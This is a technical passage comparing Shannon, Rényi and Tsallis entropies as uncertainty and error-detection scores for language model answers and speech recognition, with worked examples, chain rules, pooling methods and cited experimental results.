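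The loss also needs a sensible zero point. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* shows that adding a term that depends only on the outcome leaves the best actions unchanged but alters the entropy. For example, suppose a forecaster guesses whether it will rain and loses 1 for a wrong guess. A 50% chance of rain has an entropy of 0.5, and a 90% chance has 0.1. If rain also adds 2 to the loss whatever the guess, the entropies become 1.5 and 1.9, and the ranking reverses. Log, Brier and zero–one loss avoid this by assigning no loss to a forecast that is certain and correct.

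### Why a smallest expected loss is always concave

Let A and B be two distributions and M their average. For any fixed action, the expected loss is an average over outcomes, so

loss under M = ½ (loss under A) + ½ (loss under B).

The loss under A is at least the entropy of A, because that entropy is the smallest loss any action achieves there. The same is true of B. Every action therefore has an expected loss under M of at least

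½ (entropy of A) + ½ (entropy of B),

and so does the best action. The entropy of M cannot be lower than the average of the two entropies, which is the definition of concavity. The argument works for unequal weights too.

Someone who knows whether A or B applies can choose the best action for each, while someone who doesn't must use the same action for both. The extra knowledge cannot increase the expected loss, because the person who has it can ignore it.

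Above order 1, Rényi entropy is not concave in general, so it is not in general the smallest expected loss of any decision problem. There are exceptions for small numbers of outcomes, and at order 2 it is concave when there are only two, such as true and false. The min-entropy is not concave even for two outcomes. It is 0.693 for a fair coin, 0 for a certain outcome and 0.105 for a 90/10 choice. Averaging the certain outcome and the fair coin with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives the 90/10 choice, so concavity would require its entropy to be at least 0.139, the weighted average of their entropies. The logarithm in G-NLL therefore preserves the ranking given by zero–one loss but not the concavity.

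### Measuring disagreement between models or prompts

Concavity matters in practice when an operator asks several models the same question, or asks one model the question in several wordings, and averages the predictions. If two models each give Ottawa and Toronto a probability of 0.5, the average is 50/50. The average is also 50/50 if one model is certain of Ottawa and the other of Toronto, but then the uncertainty comes entirely from disagreement between the models.

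The usual way to separate the two cases is to calculate

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average of the models' entropies.

With Shannon entropy, this is 0 in the first case and 0.693 in the second. Researchers often call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could remove, and the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain.

Suppose one model assigns a probability of 1 to an answer and another assigns equal probability to 1,000 answers, including that one. The average of the two distributions gives the first model's answer a probability of 0.5005 and each of the other 999 a probability of 0.0005.

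| Entropy | Average of the two entropies | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 3.454 | 4.143 | +0.69 |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | 0.500 | 0.749 | +0.25 |
| 1 − p_max (zero–one loss) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Rényi, q = 2 | 3.454 | 1.383 | −2.07 |

When an entropy comes from a loss, the disagreement is the expected reduction in loss from learning which model is right before acting. Under log loss it is 0.69, close to the maximum of ln 2 for two equally weighted models, because seeing the answer would nearly always reveal which model produced it. Under zero–one loss it is 0, because the first model's answer is as good a guess as any even if the second model is right. Learning which one is right would therefore not improve the guess.

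The Rényi result would mean that this knowledge causes a loss of 2.07, which makes no sense because one is free to ignore the information. An operator looking for the greatest disagreement would also rank two identical models, whose disagreement is 0, above a pair in which one model is certain and the other is completely uncertain. No threshold on the difference can correct this, because the order is wrong as well as the scale.

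Concavity rules out negative values but does not determine which concave entropy to use. Hofman and colleagues compared the disagreement measures from the three losses on two further tasks. In the first, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had to recognize images from other datasets as unfamiliar. With an ensemble of networks and images from CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.860 for log loss, 0.852 for Brier loss and 0.762 for zero–one loss. Log loss also performed best with the other two unfamiliar datasets and with two other ways of generating varied predictions.

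In the second task, the system chose which images people should label next, so that it could learn from as few labels as possible. The zero–one measure consistently worked best. Hofman and colleagues suggest that a new label is most informative when the networks disagree about the most likely class, which this measure detects. The final models were also judged by zero–one loss. Detecting unfamiliar images has no such obvious loss, and Hofman and colleagues found the best measure for that task by experiment rather than from theory.

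Many scores for language model answers avoid this issue because they use only one model's distribution. Aichberger and colleagues note that uncertainty about the model itself is hard to measure when the model has billions of parameters. Comparing a few models or prompts is easier, but the operator still has to match answers that mean the same thing before averaging their probabilities.

### Replies on behalf of Rényi entropy

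A supporter of Rényi entropy can measure disagreement without subtracting entropies, by using the Rényi divergence of order 2 between each model's distribution p and the average m. This divergence, ln Σ (p²/m), is never negative. It is 0.69 for each of the two models above, so their average disagreement is also 0.69. The measure gives identical models a disagreement of 0, but it does not split the total entropy into two parts.

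Another response to the objection is to use Rényi entropy only to rank single distributions. Concavity does not affect such a ranking, so the objection does not apply to a system that calculates one Rényi entropy per answer and flags the highest values.

The scale matters again when someone subtracts entropies. Rényi entropy of order 2, Tsallis entropy of order 2 and the spherical entropy 1 − √(Σ p²) all rank single distributions identically, but for the certain and the uniform model they give disagreements of −2.07, +0.25 and +0.02, respectively. Each positive value is a reduction in expected loss under some loss function, so an operator choosing between Tsallis and spherical entropy needs to know how bad a mistake is.

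## Whether dependence between tokens calls for a non-additive entropy

Another argument for Tsallis entropy is that text requires a non-additive entropy because each token depends on the tokens before it, while additive entropies assume that the parts of a system are independent. Da Costa and Modenesi make a similar argument. They say that the framework built on Shannon entropy assumes information is additive and works well for weakly correlated data, but they list natural language among the systems that violate its conditions.

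Tokens do depend on one another, but additive entropies do not assume otherwise.

### What additivity requires

Additivity means that if two parts are independent, the entropy of the pair is the sum of their entropies. It implies nothing about dependent parts.

Suppose a model's first token is "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, and its second token always repeats the first. Only two pairs are possible, each with probability 1/2, so the Shannon entropy of the pair is 0.693 nats. This value fully accounts for the dependence because it is calculated from the probabilities of the pairs. It would be wrong only if someone treated the tokens as independent and added 0.693 twice.

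The Tsallis rule for independent parts fails in the same way. At q = 2, it gives 0.75, as for two independent tosses, but the true entropy of the pair is 0.5. The extra term depends only on the two separate entropies, so it is −0.25 whether the second token always repeats the first, always differs from it or is independent of it. It therefore cannot model correlation, although da Costa and Modenesi treat it as if it does. Jizba and Korbel point out that rules of this kind hold only for independent events. Furuichi gives examples, at orders 0.8 and 1.8, of dependent pairs whose entropy is above the rule's value and others whose entropy is below it.

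Rényi entropy is additive, yet it ranks distributions exactly as Tsallis entropy of the same order does. This holds for distributions over whole answers, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. So if we know the exact entropy over whole answers, non-additivity cannot change the ranking.

### A chain rule for Tsallis entropy

Tsallis entropy does have a rule for dependent parts. Let x be the first token and y the second. The probability of the pair is p(x) p(y | x), so

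Σ p(x, y)^q = Σ p(x)^q × (Σ p(y | x)^q),

where the inner sum runs over the second token. By the definition of Tsallis entropy, the inner sum is 1 − (q − 1)S(y | x), where S(y | x) is the entropy of the second token after a particular x. Substituting this into the formula for the pair gives

S(x, y) = S(x) + Σ p(x)^q S(y | x).

Furuichi credits this rule to Daróczy and extends it by induction to any number of variables. For a language model, the earlier variables form the prefix, the part of the answer already written. Because p^q = p × p^(q − 1), we can write the sum over prefixes as an average over the prefixes that the model generates:

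Tsallis entropy of the answer = sum over positions of the expected value of P(prefix)^(q − 1) × S(next token | prefix).

The empty prefix has probability 1, and positions after the end of an answer add nothing. At q = 1, every weight is 1 and the formula becomes Shannon's chain rule.

In the Canada example at q = 2, the first token has an entropy of 0.62. The only other uncertain token comes after "It is" and has an entropy of 0.32. The model reaches this token 30% of the time and its weight is also 0.3, so it adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.029. The total is 0.649, which matches the value calculated from the four whole answers.

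Leaving out the weight would give 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.716. Furuichi proves that this unweighted total is never too low for orders above 1 and never too high for orders below 1. Replacing the Shannon entropy of each token with its Tsallis entropy and averaging the sums over samples therefore does not give the Tsallis entropy of the answer.

### What the weights do to a long answer

As a prefix gets longer, it becomes less probable, so its weight shrinks when q is above 1 and grows when q is below 1. The table shows this effect for tokens that are independent fair coin tosses. Each toss has an entropy of 0.5 at q = 2 and 0.828 at q = 1/2.

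| Position | Weight, q = 2 | Amount added | Total so far | Weight, q = 1/2 | Amount added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 2 | 1.66 | 3.66 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 4 | 3.31 | 9.31 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 62 |

For q > 1, the Tsallis entropy of a sequence cannot exceed 1 / (q − 1), because Σ p^q cannot be negative. At q = 2, if each token is a fair coin flip, the first three tokens supply seven-eighths of that maximum. Real tokens are usually less evenly balanced, but even if every token is a 90/10 choice, the first 20 supply 98% of the maximum. Those 20 tokens may be only the opening sentence of a biography, and all later tokens together can add only the remaining 2%.

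Putting independent choices in a different order leaves the total Tsallis entropy unchanged, so the formula does not give more weight to early mistakes than to late ones. Once the total is near its ceiling, further uncertainty adds little. Converting the total to Rényi entropy removes the ceiling without changing the ranking.

At q = 1/2, the tenth token contributes 30% of the total. When the choices are uneven, rare prefixes have the largest weights, so a few of them can account for much of the entropy.

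### Estimating the total from samples

The changing weights make the total hard to estimate for long answers. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each an independent 90/10 choice, so its Shannon entropy is 32.5 nats. Averaging the surprises of ten sampled answers estimates this with a standard error of about 2.1 nats, while adding up the token entropies in any one answer gives 32.5 nats.

For order 2 we need Σ p², the average probability of a sampled answer. A typical sample contains about ten of the unlikely tokens, but 88% of the sum comes from answers with no more than two, which turn up only about once in 500 samples. An estimate from ten samples will therefore usually be far too low. For order 1/2, just over half of Σ √p comes from answers with 25 or more unlikely tokens, which are even rarer and turn up about once in 76,000 samples.

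Only a tiny gap below 1 distinguishes the Tsallis entropy of order 2 of one long answer from that of another. An estimate may look accurate even if it gets this gap wrong, since any reasonable estimate rounds to 1. Rényi entropy of order 2 requires the same sum of squared probabilities and is equally hard to estimate, so the difficulty comes from the order and not from non-additivity.

Length is less of a problem for Shannon entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, rely on a theorem that as a sampled answer gets longer, its average surprise per token approaches the average token entropy along that answer. The theorem does not require later tokens to behave like earlier ones. These averages can still differ between answers, so one sample may not represent them all.

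### When Rényi entropy exceeds the sum of its parts

Rényi entropy also shows that additivity and dependence are separate. Suppose two tokens can each be common or rare. The probability is 0.6 that both are common, 0.2 that only the first is rare, 0.2 that only the second is rare, and 0 that both are rare. Each token is therefore common with probability 0.8.

| | Shannon | Rényi, q = 2 | Tsallis, q = 2 |
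|---|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.320 |
| Sum of the two | 1.001 | 0.771 | 0.640 |
| The actual pair | 0.950 | 0.821 | 0.560 |
| The pair if the tokens were independent | 1.001 | 0.771 | 0.538 |

In this example, dependence lowers the Shannon entropy of the pair from 1.001 to 0.950, since each token carries some information about the other. But it raises the Rényi entropy of order 2 from 0.771 to 0.821, even though Rényi entropy is additive. Rényi entropy of this order depends on how often two draws give the same pair. The dependence removes the unlikely outcome in which both tokens are rare, but it also lowers the probability of the most common pair from 0.64 to 0.6, which has a larger effect at this order.

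The sum of the separate Rényi entropies is therefore not a reliable upper limit on the entropy of the whole. Tsallis entropy of order 2 never exceeds the corresponding sum, but it is not a reliable guide to dependence either. Furuichi defines the Tsallis mutual entropy as the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair. In this example it is 0.080 for the dependent tokens and 0.102 for independent tokens with the same separate probabilities, so the independent tokens appear more closely related. Shannon mutual information is 0.051 for the dependent tokens and 0 for the independent ones.

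### The argument from extensivity

Tsallis made a better argument for his entropy in the dispute over maximum entropy. In some systems, the number of possible states grows so slowly with size that Shannon entropy is not extensive, meaning it does not grow in proportion to the number of elements.

Ferro and colleagues give the example of a chain of bits that changes value a fixed number of times, regardless of its length. With exactly two changes, there are 72 possible chains of 10 bits, 9,702 of 100 bits and 997,002 of 1,000 bits. The number grows roughly as the square of the length, so if all chains are equally likely, the Tsallis entropy of order 1/2 is nearly proportional to length. An equivalent language model would make only two free decisions in a text, whether it was writing a paragraph or a book.

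The suitable entropy depends on the growth law. In *When do generalized entropies apply?*, Hanel and Thurner (2011) derive which entropy suits each growth law in physical systems, and da Costa and Modenesi present a similar list. The table assumes that all texts of length N are equally likely.

| Number of possible texts | Extensive entropy | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| exponential, μ^N | Shannon | N ln μ |
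| power law, N^ρ | Tsallis, with q = 1 − 1/ρ | ρ(N − 1) |
| stretched exponential, e^(λN^γ) with γ between 0 and 1 | Σ p (ln 1/p)^δ, with δ = 1/γ | λ^(1/γ) × N |

No order of Tsallis entropy grows in proportion to N under stretched-exponential growth. The entropy grows faster than N below order 1, grows as N^γ at order 1, and levels off above order 1. The entropy in the last row instead averages a power of the surprise, which is the square when γ is 1/2.

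Dependence alone does not put a system in the second or third row. If every second token repeats the one before it, the tokens are strongly dependent, but the number of possible texts still grows exponentially with length and Shannon entropy is extensive. Hanel and Thurner write that the common claim that long-range correlations make generalized entropies necessary is "certainly not true in general". They consider sequences of zeros and ones in which the number of ones has an upper limit. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially if that limit is a fixed share of the length, however small. If the limit is a fixed number, Tsallis entropy is extensive instead. Ferro and colleagues, who favour generalized entropies for some problems, agree that correlations as such are not the issue.

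In *Asymptotically scale-invariant occupancy of phase space makes the entropy Sq extensive*, Tsallis, Gell-Mann and Sato (2005) expect Shannon entropy to be extensive when correlations are only local, and find that Tsallis entropy is extensive under certain correlations that persist at every scale. Whether Tsallis entropy is needed for text therefore depends on how fast the number of plausible texts grows with their length.

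### How fast does the number of plausible texts grow?

The number of texts that a language model can produce grows exponentially with length. No token has a probability of exactly zero, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^N sequences of N tokens. Nearly all of these are nonsense, so a more useful count is the effective number of texts, e^H, where H is the Shannon entropy.

That number grows exponentially if the language has a positive entropy rate, meaning that the average uncertainty about the next character stays above some positive minimum, however much earlier text one has read. Shannon estimated this uncertainty by asking people to guess the next letter of English texts, and thought that it levelled off after about 100 characters. Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed the data in 1990 and proposed that the entropy of a text grows roughly as the square root of its length, which would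 make the entropy rate zero. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) notes that Hilberg's formula fitted estimates for passages of up to about 100 characters, and that a zero rate would mean that the infinite past completely determines each character.

Hilberg's original hypothesis would not support Tsallis entropy even if it were true. If H grows as √N, then e^H grows as a stretched exponential, and the appropriate entropy is the average squared surprise. Tsallis entropy is appropriate when e^H grows as a power of N, which would require H to grow only as the logarithm of N.

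Most researchers now think that the entropy rate is positive. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) places the zero-rate hypothesis outside the mainstream. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) calls Hilberg's original version too strong and uses a relaxed one, in which the entropy rate is positive and the average entropy per symbol approaches it slowly. Under the relaxed version there are long-range dependencies, but the part of the entropy proportional to length eventually dominates, so growth is exponential and Shannon entropy is extensive.

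The question has reopened because researchers can now use language models to measure predictability over much longer passages. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) calculated the average surprise per character of real text under four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web pages, it kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau, but on poems it seemed to level off. These values are upper limits on the entropy of the language, since a better model might predict the text better.

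Scheibner and colleagues consider the web results consistent with a rate of zero, but they also found that entropy fell much more slowly than data from shorter passages would suggest. If the number of plausible texts followed a power law, the entropy of the next character would fall about tenfold between 1,000 and 10,000 characters. Under Hilberg's square-root law, it would fall about threefold. A slow decline is hard to reconcile with either law, but the power law fits worse, and it is the only one of the two that favours Tsallis entropy.

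Text that models generate need not follow the same law as human text. Yang and colleagues measure the variety of model outputs with a branching factor B, the effective number of choices per token, so there are effectively B^N answers of N tokens. Training a model to follow instructions reduced B by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Even if B stayed at 1.2, there would be about 83 million effective answers of 100 tokens, and the number would keep growing exponentially with length. Growth would be slower than exponential only if B approached 1 as answers became longer.

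Yang and colleagues did find that B often falls as an answer proceeds, which leaves that possibility open. But they removed the least likely tokens before sampling, which may partly explain why their result differs from the rising token entropy others found in long generated texts. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) estimated positive entropy rates for essays from 18 models, about 0.6 bits per word compared with 0.72 for written American English. This is weak evidence because the method used contexts of at most six symbols and gave impossible negative values for two sets of essays.

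How entropy grows with text length may also depend on its order. Suppose a model gives the same fixed refusal 10% of the time and otherwise writes varied answers. Its Shannon entropy can grow in proportion to their length, but its Rényi entropy of order 2 cannot exceed −ln(0.1²) = 4.6, because the refusal alone contributes 0.01 to Σ p². Dębowski (2023), in *Repetition and recurrence times*, discusses a possible sign of such a difference in novels. The distance one must read before some string of k characters repeats grows more slowly than exponentially in k, although the Shannon entropy rate is probably positive. For sources with short memory, the logarithm of that distance grows as the same power of k as the min-entropy. Natural language does not meet this condition because words tend to come in bursts, so we cannot tell from the novels how fast the min-entropy grows.

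### Does grammar produce a power law?

Deppman (2026), in *Tsallis Entropy derived from the Chaitin-Kolmogorov Informational Entropy*, argues that grammar leads to Tsallis entropy. Grammar forbids most strings of letters, and Deppman assumes that its effect on the length of the shortest program that produces a string follows a power law. Deppman supports this with an observed regularity of language and a simulation.

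Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, with an exponent of about 0.4 to 0.6. But the law describes the vocabulary of one text, not the number of texts that could be written with it. Even a two-word vocabulary allows 2^N texts of N words.

In the simulation, Deppman generated random strings, discarded those that broke certain rules about letters and spaces, and found that the surviving fraction roughly followed a power of the length, with an exponent of −0.31 in one case. If the fraction were exactly L^(−0.31), about 9% of strings with 2,000 symbols would survive. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, that leaves 0.09 × 2^2000 strings. The number of allowed strings would therefore still grow exponentially with length rather than as a power law, and their Shannon entropy would still grow in proportion to length. At 2,000 symbols, the entropy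 would be about 1,384 nats, compared with 1,386 without the rules.

The orders that Deppman derives for natural languages, from −1.5 to −0.67, would also be unusable for scoring answers, because at a negative order the least likely tokens contribute the most to Σ p^q. At q = −1, a token with a probability of one in a million adds a million to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds 1.1.

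### Whether an uncertainty score should be extensive

Even if the number of plausible texts followed a power law, an operator would still need a reason to want an extensive score, because the thermodynamic requirement that entropy be extensive does not carry over to error detection. Doubling a text's length does not necessarily double its chance of containing an error, since the added words may be boilerplate or repetition. In the mathematics experiments with Rényi entropy, the score of order 1/4 was nearly proportional to the answer's length and detected errors less well than the score of order 1/2.

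*The typical set and entropy in stochastic systems with arbitrary phase space* (2021) uses generalized entropies to describe systems with any growth law, but these entropies generally do not obey the ordinary chain rule, so token entropies cannot simply be added.

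## Pooling token scores: when the choice changes a ranking or a confidence

Most systems calculate an entropy for each token's distribution and pool the results by sum, mean or maximum, rather than calculating the entropy of a whole answer. Rényi and Tsallis entropies of the same order rank single distributions identically, but they can rank answers differently after pooling.

### One large doubt or ten small ones

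Suppose two answers have ten tokens each. In answer A, nine tokens have probability 1, and the tenth is drawn from 100 equally likely surnames. In answer B, the probability at every position is split 90/10 between two candidate tokens.

| Token entropy | Sum for A | Sum for B | Maximum for A | Maximum for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 4.61 | 3.25 | 4.61 | 0.325 |
| Rényi, q = 2 | 4.61 | 1.98 | 4.61 | 0.198 |
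| Tsallis, q = 2 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Rényi, q = 1/2 | 4.61 | 4.70 | 4.61 | 0.470 |
| Tsallis, q = 1/2 | 18 | 5.30 | 18 | 0.530 |

Answer A is more uncertain than answer B by summed Shannon entropy and by summed Rényi entropy at q = 2, but less uncertain by summed Tsallis entropy at q = 2. The mean gives the same rankings as the sum because the answers have the same length.

The reversal comes from the conversion between the two families, which at q = 2 is

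Tsallis = 1 − e^(−Rényi).

Switching from Rényi to Tsallis entropy of order 2 hardly changes a small entropy but shrinks a large one. The 90/10 token goes from 0.198 to 0.18, while the surname goes from 4.61 to 0.99. Since a Tsallis entropy of order 2 is always below 1, no single token can score higher than six 90/10 tokens combined, which total 1.08.

Below order 1, the conversion stretches large entropies instead. At q = 1/2, the surname has a Tsallis entropy of 18, which makes A far more uncertain than B, while the Rényi sums make B slightly more uncertain. Summed Tsallis entropy doesn't always rank many small doubts above one large one. For these two answers, its ranking reverses at an order of about 1.27.

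Scoring each answer by its maximum token entropy gives the same ranking under Rényi and Tsallis entropy of the same order, because converting one to the other is an increasing function. Sums can rank answers differently because they also depend on how far apart the token entropies are, which the conversion changes. Changing the order can still change the ranking by maximum, because it can reverse the ranking of two single tokens. All five rows agree on the maximum here only because the surname is so much more uncertain than a 90/10 choice.

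Adding up the tokens' Tsallis entropies does not give the Tsallis entropy of the whole answer. If B's tokens are independent, its exact Tsallis entropy at q = 2 is 1 − 0.82^10 = 0.863, which is below A's 0.99. The exact value therefore gives the same ranking as Rényi entropy, and only the sum reverses it.

At q = 2, each token's entropy is the probability that two draws differ, so the sum can still be read as the expected number of positions at which they differ. That number might be useful to someone who pays for each corrected word, but A is the bigger concern for someone who needs the whole answer to be right. If the model's probabilities are accurate, any surname it picks has a 1% chance of being right, whereas the most likely version of B has a probability of 0.9^10, or 35%.

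### A direct test in speech recognition

*Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation* (Laptev and Ginsburg, 2022) includes an early direct comparison of these entropies. A speech recogniser predicts pieces of words, much as a language model predicts tokens, so confidence in a word has to be computed from its pieces. Laptev and Ginsburg wanted to flag wrongly transcribed words and were concerned about overconfident models, which they define as models whose wrong predictions have a median probability above 0.9.

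Laptev and Ginsburg tested two speech recognisers trained on audiobooks. One, a connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model, has a vocabulary of 128 word pieces and uses an average of three per word. The other, a transducer, has 1,024 pieces and averages 1.8 per word. They tried entropy orders of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and pooled confidences by mean, minimum (which corresponds to maximum entropy) and product.

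They converted each entropy H into a confidence in two ways, where H_max is the entropy of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary:

linear confidence = 1 − H / H_max

exponential confidence = (e^(−H) − e^(−H_max)) / (1 − e^(−H_max))

These conversions can produce very different numbers. For a 90/10 choice between two of the 1,024 word pieces, the confidences at q = 1/3 are:

| Conversion | Tsallis | Rényi |
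|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| Exponential | 0.525 | 0.585 |

With minimum pooling, the four versions still rank all words in the same order. The table gives results for the transducer on the harder of two sets of recordings. Laptev and Ginsburg tested all four versions only at order 1/3.

| Order | AUROC, all versions tested | ECE, linear Tsallis | ECE, linear Rényi | ECE, exponential Rényi | ECE, exponential Tsallis |
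|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.8824 | – | 0.0694 | – | 0.4400 |
| 1/3 | 0.8585 | 0.0291 | 0.0593 | 0.1932 | 0.2895 |
| 1/2 | 0.8172 | – | 0.0406 | – | 0.2677 |

At order 1/3, the calibration error differed tenfold between Rényi and Tsallis entropy, but the AUROC was the same to four decimal places. The choice between them therefore changed the reported confidence but not which words ranked as most suspect. Lowering the order, which gives unlikely word pieces more weight, did change the ranking and raised the AUROC. The gain was exactly the same with Rényi entropy, so the non-additivity of Tsallis entropy did not contribute to it.

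The low error of the linear Tsallis confidence is less impressive given that the recogniser's word error rate on these recordings was only 5.1% and this conversion gives nearly every word a confidence close to 1. The highest possible Tsallis entropy is about 151 at this order and vocabulary size, so ordinary uncertainty barely lowers the confidence.

Laptev and Ginsburg prefer the exponential conversion because its values fill the range from 0 to 1, which makes a threshold easier to adjust. To measure this, they take the share of wrong words flagged minus the share of correct words flagged and average it over all thresholds. The average was 0.307 for exponential Tsallis confidence and 0.009 for the linear version. An operator who sets the threshold using labelled examples could use either conversion.

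Converting entropies to confidences before pooling can also change a ranking. At q = 2, a token's Rényi entropy H gives a confidence of e^(−H) = Σ p², which is one minus its Tsallis entropy. Averaging these confidences over the ten tokens gives 0.901 for answer A and 0.82 for answer B, so B ranks as less certain, even though A has the higher average Rényi entropy. Multiplying them gives 0.01 for A and 0.137 for B, so A ranks as less certain, as it does by summed Rényi entropy.

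### The comparison with Shannon entropy

Laptev and Ginsburg's main comparison changes both the entropy and the pooling method. They chose product pooling for Shannon entropy because it worked best with that entropy, and mean or minimum pooling for Tsallis entropy of order 1/3. The table gives the AUROC of the exponential confidences on the harder recordings.

| Score | CTC model | Transducer |
|---|---|---|
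| Shannon, product | 0.854 | 0.782 |
| Tsallis, mean | 0.903 | 0.795 |
| Tsallis, minimum | 0.880 | 0.859 |

For the transducer, pooling Tsallis confidences by minimum instead of mean raised AUROC by 0.063. Switching from Shannon entropy with product pooling to Tsallis entropy with mean pooling raised AUROC by only 0.014, and lowered it from 0.749 to 0.725 on the easier recordings. Laptev and Ginsburg give no result for Shannon entropy with minimum pooling, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the entropy.

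Shannon entropy detected errors better than Tsallis entropy in some noisy conditions, such as with the CTC model when the noise was as loud as the speech. Laptev and Ginsburg suggest that so much noise had already lowered the model's confidence enough that its probabilities needed no further softening.

They also ran the recognisers on noise with no speech, so every transcribed word was invented. They set each threshold to remove about 5% of the correct words on ordinary recordings. For the CTC model, Shannon entropy with product pooling then removed 40% of the invented words, and Tsallis entropy with minimum pooling removed 38%. For the transducer, the Shannon method removed 21% and the Tsallis method removed 39%.

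In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a spoken dialogue system in which a recogniser passes its transcript to a language model. They used the Tsallis confidence as a baseline for small neural networks trained to detect errors from the recogniser's internal activations. They adjusted the threshold on the Tsallis confidence so that both methods had almost the same false alarm rate, which makes the scale of the final score irrelevant.

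| Recordings | Errors found by Tsallis confidence | Errors found by trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Financial calls | 23.7% | 58.0% |
| Accented English | 13.3% | 39.4% |
| OpenHermes (spoken instructions, not used in training) | 75.0% | 43.6% |

The baseline may understate how well Tsallis entropy detects errors. Peng and colleagues used a transducer with 1,024 word pieces but averaged the token scores, which had done much worse than taking the minimum on Laptev and Ginsburg's transducer. Better pooling would still miss errors to which the recogniser assigns almost all the probability, which Peng and colleagues blame for the low detection rates on financial calls and accented speech.

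### Recalibrating the pooled score

Operators can fix a badly scaled confidence with held-out labelled answers. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, fit a logistic curve to the pooled confidence score s:

probability of being correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × s + b))).

They learn the constants a and b from validation data. If a is positive, the curve leaves the ranking unchanged.

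A logistic curve can shift and stretch a score but can't remove every nonlinear difference, so two versions of the same score may still differ slightly after the fit. Isotonic regression, another common method, fits the best curve that never decreases. It depends only on the order of the held-out scores, so two scores that rank all words identically produce the same confidences, apart from small differences when it interpolates between held-out values. If 93% of the held-out words with the same score as the 90/10 word piece were correct, isotonic regression could replace 0.996, 0.923, 0.585 and 0.525 all with 0.93.

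A difference in ECE between two entropies is therefore weak evidence for either one unless researchers have recalibrated both on the same held-out data. Recalibrating with an increasing function cannot undo the reversal of answers A and B, because it keeps the order of their pooled scores.

### Order and temperature

An order other than 1 has much in common with a change in temperature. Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises every probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total:

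new p = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T).

Sampling at temperature T raises each token probability p to the power q = 1/T, then divides by the sum Σ p^q. The Rényi and Tsallis entropies of order q are both computed from this sum. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* points out that the logarithm of this sum is 1 − q times the Rényi entropy. The sampler used by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues draws tokens at temperature 1/q and already computes the sum at each step, so it can estimate the Rényi entropy of order q without running the model again.

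So order 1/2 corresponds to a temperature of 2, which turns a 90/10 split into 75/25. Order 2 corresponds to a temperature of 1/2, which turns the same 90/10 split into about 99/1.

The Rényi entropy of order q is an average of expected surprise over a range of temperatures, and it generally differs from the Shannon entropy at temperature 1/q. Suppose we draw a token at temperature 1/s but measure its surprise using the original probabilities. The expected surprise is minus the slope of ln Σ p^s as s changes. Because ln Σ p^s is zero at s = 1, averaging the expected surprise over all s between q and 1 gives exactly the Rényi entropy of order q. For the 90/10 choice, the expected surprise rises from 0.325 at s = 1 to 0.655 at s = 1/2, and its average over that range is 0.470, the Rényi entropy of order 1/2. At temperature 2 the choice becomes 75/25, which has a Shannon entropy of 0.562.

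Laptev and Ginsburg also compare orders below 1 to a higher temperature, which softens overconfident probabilities. Oneață and colleagues had earlier learned a separate temperature for each combination of token score and pooling method. They used a recogniser with 5,000 word pieces and tested it on TED talks. The table gives the AUROC.

| Token score | Pooling | Original temperature | Learned temperature |
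|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | sum | 0.776 | 0.835 |
| Shannon entropy | minimum confidence | 0.790 | 0.835 |
| Shannon entropy | mean | 0.783 | 0.825 |
| Log probability of the top token | sum | 0.800 | 0.811 |
| Log probability of the top token | minimum confidence | 0.806 | 0.807 |
| Log probability of the top token | mean | 0.803 | 0.807 |

Unlike the constants a and b, the temperature changes the token probabilities before pooling, so it can change the ranking. Shannon entropy was the worse token score at the original temperature but the better one at the learned temperature, which also removed the difference between sum and minimum pooling.

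This makes Shannon entropy at a learned temperature a strong alternative to entropies with an adjustable order. Laptev and Ginsburg compared Tsallis entropy with Shannon entropy only at the original temperature, so their results don't show whether changing the order has any advantage over changing the temperature.

### When a service shows only the top few tokens

People who use a model through an online service rarely see its full distribution. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

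The hidden tokens affect each order differently. Suppose there are 100,000 of them with a total probability of 0.01. At q = 2, their squared probabilities add up to at most 0.01² = 0.0001. They contribute at most 0.01 × ln(100,000 / 0.01) = 0.161 to Shannon entropy, which happens when they are equally likely. At q = 1/2, the square roots of their probabilities can add up to √(0.01 × 100,000) = 31.6, and the Tsallis formula doubles this. The table gives the largest possible error from leaving out the hidden tokens.

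| Total hidden probability | Tsallis, q = 2 | Shannon | Tsallis, q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.161 | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.002 | 6.3 |

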